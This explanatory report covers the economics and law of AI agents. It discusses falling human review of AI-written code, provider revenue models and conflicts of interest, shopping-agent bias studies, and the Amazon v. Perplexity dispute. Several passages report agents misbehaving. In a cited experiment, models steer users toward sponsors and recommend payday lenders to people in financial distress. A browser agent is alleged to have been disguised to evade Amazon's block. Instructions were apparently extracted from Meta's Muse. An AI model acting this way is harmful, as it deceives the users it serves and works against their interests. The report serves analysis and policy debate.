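Whether it pays to drop review depends on how much errors cost and who bears that cost. To extend the invented example, suppose that a finished task earns £20. One percent of reviewed tasks contain an error, compared with 5% of those that hardly anyone reviews. Ignoring wages and the price of the agents, one worker would bring in the following amounts each day:

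| Cost of each error | Firm that reviews 48 tasks | Firm that hardly reviews 480 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| £100, all paid by the firm | £912 | £7,200 |
| £1,000, all paid by the firm | £480 | A loss of £14,400 |
| £1,000, of which the firm pays £100 | £912, while others lose £432 | £7,200, while others lose £21,600 |

When errors cost little, the careless firm easily outcompetes the careful one. It could cut its price to £7 a task and still bring in £960 a day. A careful firm that matched this price would bring in £288 a day, which might not pay for a skilled reviewer. The careful firm could lose its customers or its profit even if it did nothing wrong.

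Careful review becomes the more profitable policy once an error costs the firm more than about £367, and no regulator has to require it. Firms therefore have a good reason to keep checking payments and safety-critical software even if they stop reading routine emails.

In the last row, each error does £1,000 of damage but the firm pays only £100. Dropping review is profitable for the firm even though the total damage far exceeds its earnings. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Catalini and colleagues argue that unverified agents will create a large externality. They propose liability rules that would make firms pay for more of the harm. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to last under these conditions, because a firm that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage.

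Even when a firm bears the full cost of its errors, it may misjudge those that are rare and very large. A firm that makes 24 small mistakes a day soon learns what they cost, but one that faces a disaster every ten years may go nine years in which review looks like a waste of money. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. The prospect of such losses had not been enough to prevent the failure. Branwen did not find the failure surprising, because a high-frequency trading firm cannot put many people in the loop and stay profitable.

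Customers can also reward careful firms. Catalini and colleagues expect reliable verification to become a competitive advantage, with firms charging for results they guarantee. For this to work, buyers must be able to tell which firms really check their work, or the guarantee must cost the seller money when the work is bad.

### Revenue and adoption

Customers are paying for AI. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, at more than $20 billion for 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The figure for 2024 was $6 billion. Later reports give much higher figures but rely on unnamed sources. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), and Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion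 at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

These totals combine agents with chatbots and other services, so it is impossible to tell from them how much agents bring in. They also measure customer spending, which can rise well before customers know whether it was worthwhile.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

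Profits may be flat because agents do not yet save much money. The gains may also take time to arrive, as they did with earlier information technology, which paid off only after firms reorganised their work around it. Competition could also keep profits flat. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with agents and then cuts its prices, customers get the gain and profits barely move. A firm that refused to use agents would still fall behind. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that firms face no pressure to delegate.

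### What happened when programmers delegated more

Programming offers better evidence because software projects record who wrote and checked each change. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

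By Amdahl's law, if coding had become 2.8 times as fast and releases rose to 1.3 times their earlier level, coding would have made up only about 36% of the work behind a release. This is a rough illustration, since the 2.8 figure uses the top of the range (a 180% increase) and more activity does not always mean faster work. It is consistent with other steps, such as review and testing, now limiting output. Downloads stayed flat, which suggests that people may not want much more software.

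*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

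The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. Their estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools, and two other statistical methods gave much smaller estimates of the effect of adoption. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so each pull request became far more expensive.

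Review then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by moving review to software. The proportion of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the proportion that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before because the total had grown so much, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

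Reviewing AI-written code does not seem to be quicker than reviewing a colleague's. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after the researchers allowed for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, so the extra burden may take different forms in different places.

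Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for much of it. The review rate for contributors the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, so some of the difference reflects how these contributors already worked.

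At the company that He and colleagues studied, reducing human review did no obvious harm. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller proportion of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A manager with those figures would have little reason to restore the old level of review. However, the figures do not cover service failures, security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The company had also set a target for the number of merged pull requests, which would have risen whether or not anyone understood the code.

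## How does a company profit from controlling the agent its customers use?

A provider can charge the people who use its agent, the businesses that sell to them, or advertisers who want to reach them. It can also gain indirectly when the agent feeds data to its other products or makes customers less likely to leave. Each source of income gives the provider a different interest in what the agent does.

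### Subscriptions and usage fees

Under a subscription, the user pays a fixed sum each month, so the provider earns the same whichever shop or electricity supplier the agent picks. The provider's main interest is keeping the user satisfied enough to renew.

The provider also wants to limit use, because it has to pay for the computing power behind every step an agent takes. Companies therefore cap what a subscription includes and charge heavy users more. Meta's Muse has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. OpenAI sells extra credits to subscribers who reach their limits. In November 2026 it corrected a billing error, which meant subscribers would use up their allowance on one model 40% faster. Gupta notes in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that this could lead heavy users to buy credits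 or a more expensive plan. A company that charges by usage earns more when its agent takes more steps, so it has less reason to make the agent efficient.

OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. It therefore has a strong reason to make money from the 91.5% who don't pay, and sellers and advertisers are willing to pay to reach them.

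### Commissions on purchases

A company that controls an agent can earn commissions, which are shares of the sale price that sellers pay to whoever brought the customer. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta would offer a lot of free use and expected to "profit by taking a small fee from transactions", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. In October he told investors that shopping was the most common use of Muse, Meta's agent, and that people spent an average of $200 per purchase. Meta would build tools to charge businesses for those sales, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that by then more than 10 million people had used the agent and Meta had asked the payments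 company Stripe to raise credit limits.

Meta has not published the size of its fee. If it were 3%, a household that bought $10,000 of goods a year through the agent would bring in $300, compared with $240 from a $20 monthly subscription. The fee would bring in more than the subscription if the household spent more than $8,000 a year.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per American user than Meta's existing apps, which he said bring in several hundred dollars per user a year. A 3% fee alone could do that only if the average user spent more than $10,000 a year through Muse, or about one $200 purchase a week. For his forecast to hold, people would have to hand over a large part of their shopping to Muse, or Meta would have to charge more or find other income.

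A commission also gives the provider a stake in which seller wins. Suppose the agent finds two equally good vacuum cleaners, one for $200 and one for $230, when the typical price is $250. The rates in this table are invented:

| How the provider earns money | If the agent picks the $200 offer | If it picks the $230 offer | Which offer pays the provider more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 monthly subscription | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Neither |
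| 3% from every seller | $6.00 | $6.90 | The dearer one, slightly |
| Sellers choose their rates: 3% and 8% | $6.00 | $18.40 | The dearer one, by far |
| 10% of the saving on the typical price | $5.00 | $2.00 | The cheaper one |

If every seller paid the same commission rate, the provider would gain only 90 cents from the worse choice, which is hardly worth the risk of annoying a customer. If sellers can offer different rates, the provider gains $12.40 from a choice that costs the household $30. Even a uniform commission creates some bias, because the provider earns nothing when the agent advises against buying or finds the best offer at a shop that refuses to pay commission.

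Meta is also considering a fee for helping users save money, its president Dina Powell McCormick said in September. The fee would give Meta a reason to find low prices. But Meta would presumably calculate the saving, and a high estimate of the typical price would increase the fee without helping the user.

Commissions depend on merchants agreeing to pay them and shoppers buying inside the agent, and OpenAI struggled with both. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). OpenAI would take "a small fee" on each sale, Retail Insight Network reported.

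By March 2026, only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports Walmart's finding that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website. OpenAI moved checkout back to merchants' own sites and focused on helping people find products. By September 2026, ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was "shuttered", according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?*

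Muse's early sales suggest that people are more willing to buy through an agent that does the whole errand than through a chatbot with a payment button. But Meta wasn't yet charging merchants when those sales took place, and some may leave once it does.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear to adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses an ad by matching what advertisers submit against the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they responded to before. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

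OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. In October, CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the ads would run in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had tried them. About 60,000 were active early that month, according to an estimate in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI's annualised ad revenue was $1 billion in August and $2 billion in November. It briefly reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy shopping, though OpenAI's finance chief warned against overselling that single day.

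Ads are still a small business for OpenAI, since $2 billion a year is less than $2 for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gupta summarises. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September, but OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion fits the lower figure better.

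Ads of this kind work because a person sees them. An agent that books a hotel may never show its user a web page, and Digiday points out that a banner is useless when software is completing the task. An advertiser would want to influence the agent's choice instead. Time magazine already sells ads inside stripped-down versions of its pages made for AI systems, though nobody has established how agents respond to these ads.

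Digiday suggests a more acceptable format, in which the agent names its own choice of hotel and lists a few sponsored alternatives underneath. The person could still tell the recommendation from the advertising. That would no longer be true if the agent booked the hotel without showing the list, or if the labels became hard to notice. According to AdExchanger, ChatGPT's ads first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label, but by October the box was gone and the label was off to one side. OpenAI says its ads are still distinct from its answers.

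Meta has not put ads in Muse, and OpenAI sells its dots agents on ad-free plans. But in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with a few American advertisers, according to CNA.

### Data from connected accounts

A personal agent can have access to a user's inbox, calendar and purchases, which reveal far more than the questions people type into a chatbot. The company that controls the agent can use this information to improve it, train new models or target advertising.

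Meta allows some of these uses and rules out others. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse will not share a person's conversations, or the data on the cloud computer it works from, with Meta's advertising systems. Meta does train its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out. For its other AI features, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions to choose the ads they see.

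Muse's browsing can still influence the ads a person sees. Meta disclosed this in an engineering account published when Muse launched, writing that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity", Search Engine Journal reports. When Muse visits a shop's website, the shop records an ordinary visit by the customer. Many shops run Meta's tracking code, which reports such visits to Meta so that the shops can advertise to people who looked at a product. Someone who asks Muse to compare vacuum cleaners might then see ads for them on Instagram, even though Meta's ad systems never read the request.

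Visits to shops by Meta's agent, Muse, could be worth a lot to Meta. Abdullah Al Rezwan, who writes an investment newsletter, argues that Muse may never need to carry ads, because these visits can make Meta's existing ads more valuable (described in Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*). Meta has not said how much it earns this way. It plans to offer a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read it. Shops could still report the agent's visits.

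### Lock-in through memory and integrations

People can try a different chatbot in a few minutes, but switching agents takes longer because the new one has to learn the user's preferences and gain access to their accounts. It would also have to relearn the corrections the user has given over time (Exame, 2026).

Suppose a rival agent costs $5 a month less, but moving to it takes six hours that the user values at $20 each. The savings would take two years to cover the $120 cost of moving, so a user who expects to keep an agent for less time than that would lose money by switching. The current provider could charge this user up to $5 a month more than the rival without losing them. It could also exploit this advantage less visibly, such as by having the agent make slightly worse purchases for the user.

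Good memory is also one of the main reasons to want an agent, so a provider whose agent locks customers in this way may not have meant to trap them. Whether it lets customers move their agent's memories to another provider is better evidence of its intentions.

Lock-in can also grow as more people use the same company's agent. Zuckerberg said Meta was keeping Muse free partly "to establish this Muse network", which he thinks will become more valuable as more people and businesses join, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Economists call this a network effect, and it helped Facebook keep its users. If a restaurant's Muse agent could confirm a table directly with a customer's Muse agent, for example, a customer with another company's agent might get slower service.

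### Bundling with a platform

Bundling means supplying the agent as part of a product that people already use. Google connects Gemini with its search engine and Android, Microsoft puts Copilot in Office, and Meta offers Muse inside WhatsApp, so none of them has to persuade people to install an unfamiliar app. Meta's tools for small businesses can reach about 200 million owners who already use its platforms, according to IBTimes Australia.

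A company that bundles its agent with other products can also afford to lose money on it, while a start-up that sells only an agent has to cover its costs with what the agent earns. Muse costs Meta more to run than its other services, but Meta had revenue of $64.6 billion in one quarter, mostly from ads. Zuckerberg also expects Muse to help Meta earn more from its smart glasses.

The owner of a platform can also restrict rival agents. Lawfare reports that Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search firm, from using Slack data. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, though it cites security, and the dispute is also about who may authorise an agent to enter a website.

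Model companies can put pressure on the smaller firms that build on their technology. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models while offering applications of their own. A start-up that builds a travel agent on one of these models may be paying a competitor, which could charge it more or give it slower service.

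### The conflict of interest as a principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has different interests. A standard example is an insurance broker who earns commissions from insurers. The client wants the best policy, but the broker may earn more from a different one, and the client cannot easily tell whether the broker recommended the best one. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this analysis to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), examining the agent's information advantage, its discretion and its loyalty.

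The user of a shopping agent is its principal and relies on both the software and the company behind it. The company, unlike the software, has a financial interest in commissions, and it can write instructions that override the user's. If sellers pay the company, it serves two principals with conflicting interests, since sellers want high prices and users want low ones.

People who delegate work usually protect themselves by checking it, but checking a purchase means repeating the search that the agent was supposed to save them. If an agent overspent by 4% on each of 50 purchases of $200 in a year, the household would lose $400. Checking all 50 for better offers, at 20 minutes each, would take almost 17 hours. Most people would reasonably not bother, so a provider could steer many purchases toward slightly more expensive offers without much risk of complaints.

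According to Meta, Muse keeps a full record of its actions. Such a record can show which lamp the agent bought, but not whether shops it never visited had better ones.

Instructions that researchers say they extracted from Muse show how much can depend on that hidden search. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the file, which the marketing firm Profound says it obtained on 25 September. The first instruction was to save the shopper money. Others limited Muse's web search to three shops by default, excluded prices far below the normal range and required the top five products to come from well-known merchants. Only products in Meta's own catalogue could be bought without leaving the chat.

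Profound sells software that tracks how agents treat brands, so it benefits when companies worry about that treatment. It also warns that Meta may have since changed the file. The rules also have innocent explanations, since an unusually low price can be a sign of fraud and a well-known shop is more likely to honour a refund. But the rules would still hurt a new company that tries to attract customers with low prices, and a user would have no way of knowing that the agent had dropped the company's offer.

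Profound tested Muse with 50 shopping requests from one account and found no simple preference for Meta's catalogue. The catalogue typically supplied about 60 candidate products and the web search only four, but the six products Muse displayed usually included four from the web and two from the catalogue. Meta might have earned more by favouring its catalogue, though the easier checkout for catalogue products could still lead shoppers to choose those products.

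### Accidental bias in shopping agents

An agent can favour a seller even if nobody paid for the preference. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this in a mock online shop. The researchers gave AI models shopping tasks and randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings, reviews and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected the agent's choice. For example, if an agent picked the same toothbrush twice as often in the top row as in the bottom row, the position must have caused the difference.

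The models favoured some positions over others, but not all the same ones, so a seller could not buy a single "top" place that worked on all of them. An endorsement from the shop made the models more likely to choose a product, but a "sponsored" label made them less likely to, which may give advertisers a reason to seek less obvious forms of influence. When an AI system rewrote product descriptions to suit the buying agents, small changes could increase a seller's share of sales.

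Microsoft researchers simulated a whole market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Agents for customers and agents for businesses searched for one another, asked questions, negotiated and paid. The initial experiments had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, with tasks such as ordering a meal. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search gave them the right businesses to consider, but they did worse as the number of options grew.

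All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. In a real market, a restaurant might gain more from faster software than from better food.

The two experiments show that a skewed result is weak evidence of corruption, because an agent may have picked the supplier at the top of the list or the one that answered first. Neither experiment involved a provider trying to profit from its users. To detect paid steering, a researcher would have to keep the offers the same, change only who pays the provider, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

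A provider can still benefit from an accidental bias. If it discovers that its agent favours the top row, it can sell places there or delay fixing the fault. The provider would then be responsible for the steering, even though nobody designed the original preference.

### Experiments with paid steering

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested how models behave when their instructions favour a sponsor. It covered two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each model had 100 trials in each situation.

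The situations got progressively worse for the user. In the mildest, the model recommended a flight, with a gentle instruction to prefer the sponsored one. In another, the user asked to book a particular airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsor's flight, described it more favourably and concealed the sponsorship. They also tested whether a model would advertise a study tool while answering a maths problem it could solve itself, and whether it would respond to someone in financial distress by recommending a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high interest.

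GPT-4o brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials after the user had asked for another airline. The user could ignore the suggestion, so this is much less serious than booking the wrong flight. But GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo both recommended the payday lender in all 100 trials. Better training appeared to make newer GPT models refuse to advertise unnecessary study tools, but they still promoted harmful loans, which is the more serious problem.

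These trials show that a model may follow a sponsor's instructions against the user's interests, but not that any provider gives its agents such instructions. Success rates for older models are also weak evidence of how current products behave.

Sponsored recommendations lose most of their influence when the user adds a request for a table, a defence that takes about thirty tokens (word fragments) and gives the study its title. This works well in a chat, where the user can read the table and choose, but it would help less with an agent that completes the purchase alone. A provider could also write instructions that outrank the user's and keep certain offers out of the table.

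### Will agents tip toward monopoly?

Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that the market for agents could soon tip towards one company or a handful. A market tips when a leading firm's advantages bring it more customers, who add to those advantages until rivals cannot catch up.

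His argument starts from the observation that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks. A company that cannot keep customers with a better model can instead keep them with an agent that knows their preferences and connects to their bank, calendar and email. Big technology companies can also bundle agents with their platforms, shut out rivals and buy promising challengers. The winning company would stand between buyers and sellers, where it could demand high commissions, impose unfair terms and collect valuable commercial data. It would also know enough about its users to exploit their weaknesses.

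Von Thun accepts that the market is competitive today and that many of these harms have barely begun. He names agents from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. Large customers have also changed the ranking of AI companies within a year. Anthropic, helped by its coding agent, earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $10 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's revenue measure in November was nearly 20% below its own forecast after a new model disappointed customers. If OpenAI's customers were already locked in, a disappointing model should have affected revenue less.

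However, much of this evidence comes from businesses that buy models and coding tools. A programmer can connect a different model to the same project in an afternoon, but a household that has used one personal agent for years may find switching much harder. Muse, dots and Duet launched only in the autumn of 2026, so nobody yet knows how many people will switch after a year or two. Today's intense competition could also mean that companies expect the early winner to keep the market.

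The competitors' finances give von Thun's argument some support. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, while Meta can pay for a free agent with its advertising profits. A few years of such losses could leave the market to companies that own another profitable platform.

Easy switching between models doesn't by itself answer his argument, because he expects the lock-in to come from the memories and connections around the model. Agents that let users keep those would be a better answer. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as evidence that no single company has to control the whole system. Users can run it on their own computers, store its memory there and replace the underlying model. If that model is open-weight, no provider could withdraw it or add hidden instructions that favour a sponsor.

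Shared technical standards also make it easier to switch agents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* describes the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic developed it, and the non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts the body that manages it. If a calendar service supports the protocol, agents from different companies can connect to it the same way. A user who switches still has to grant permission again, and the protocol does not transfer the old agent's memories, so FitzGerald wants users to have a right to export them.

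OpenClaw shows that an independent agent is possible, but not that most people will choose one. Someone has to install it, keep it secure and pay for the computing. Meta offers to do all of this for free. Independent agents could still limit what the large companies charge if enough customers were able to leave, even if few did.

Competition lawyers disagree about how far the history of search engines and social networks applies to AI agents. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that AI could disrupt today's dominant companies and that regulators should not simply copy the rules they designed for those companies. A capable agent could compare shops so well that customers no longer depend on a large marketplace. But the company that controls the agent could then become the next one that sellers cannot avoid.

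Providers also have a commercial reason not to abuse their position. If people discovered that an agent had picked a hotel because the hotel paid, they could no longer rely on any of its choices. OpenAI once switched off app suggestions in ChatGPT because they irritated paying subscribers, according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl that Claude would have no ads in its conversations. Both companies evidently believed that users would notice and care about promotion in their conversations.

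The need to keep users' trust protects them less when they cannot see the steering. Users complained about the app suggestions because they could see them on the screen. OpenAI reports that its ads have had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but those ads are visible and labeled. Someone who pays $230 for a vacuum cleaner may be happy with it and never learn about the $200 offer.

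## Who decides where an agent may act, and who bears the loss when it errs?

A shopping agent has to use another business's website to buy anything, and that business may not want it there. Two disputes in 2026 set users, agent providers and site owners against one another. In one, Amazon fought to keep other companies' agents out of its shop. In the other, several large American banks stopped agents from moving customers' money, or made customers responsible for whatever their agents did.

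### Amazon sues Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search Amazon's shop and place orders from the user's account. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow his company's AI products in the shop, as Judge Milan Smith recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the appeal court's opinion.

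Much of the dispute is about the user-agent string, a short description of itself that a browser sends to each website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get around the barrier.

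In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. The last demand would let Amazon turn away even an agent that identified itself properly.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even though its customers had. She wrote that Perplexity's agent, Comet, entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon"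 (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*).

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it that month while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeal court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The court began with how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

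The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so Smith treated it as a tool and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with it. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed Power entered Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission. In the Perplexity case, the court decided that Perplexity probably did not enter Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission was enough. Chesney's question about whose consent counts therefore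 remains open.

The court also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping it. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that, and because the law is mainly a criminal one, judges resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might blame it rather than Amazon for a poor purchase.

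Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the decision "an early and influential guidepost" in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, a note for retailers from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Smith was unusually explicit about its limits. He wrote that the court was not setting up a legal regime for agents, and that a different record might show Perplexity controlling the Assistant closely enough for Perplexity itself to count as entering. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers compensation for harm. He also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. An agent's visit might therefore breach a customer's contract with Amazon without being a crime.

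The reasoning in the Perplexity opinion may not apply to the newest agents. Comet runs on the user's machine, whereas Muse and OpenAI's dots work from cloud computers. If a provider's computer requests the page, Amazon could argue more plausibly that the provider has entered its site. A court might instead regard the cloud computer as another tool the user operates remotely. The opinion does not settle which view is right.

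### What remains of the lawsuit

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying on contract law instead of hacking law, and says it accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked Chesney to dismiss the complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 20 November she indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

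Chesney then dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December). Law360's public summary does not list the claims she dismissed, so it is unclear from the summary whether any contract claim survived. Both sides still have to prove their versions of the facts. In May, Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

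### Amazon blocks Muse

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon's shop from the agent. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon did not need a court's permission to do this. The August ruling stopped Amazon from using the anti-hacking law against Perplexity for the time being, but did not require it to serve anyone's agent.

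Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant over security, privacy and transparency concerns, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because secure storage lets the agent use them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Meta could store a password without letting the agent read it.

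Amazon also argues that a business should be able to choose whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). But Amazon did not apply that rule to its own buying agent. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon. Around Christmas 2025 she noticed orders from strange email addresses and discovered that Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her on its customers' behalf. She didn't mind at first, because the orders brought her customers, but then people began to complain. An agent's mistakes can therefore create work for a shop that never agreed to deal with it.

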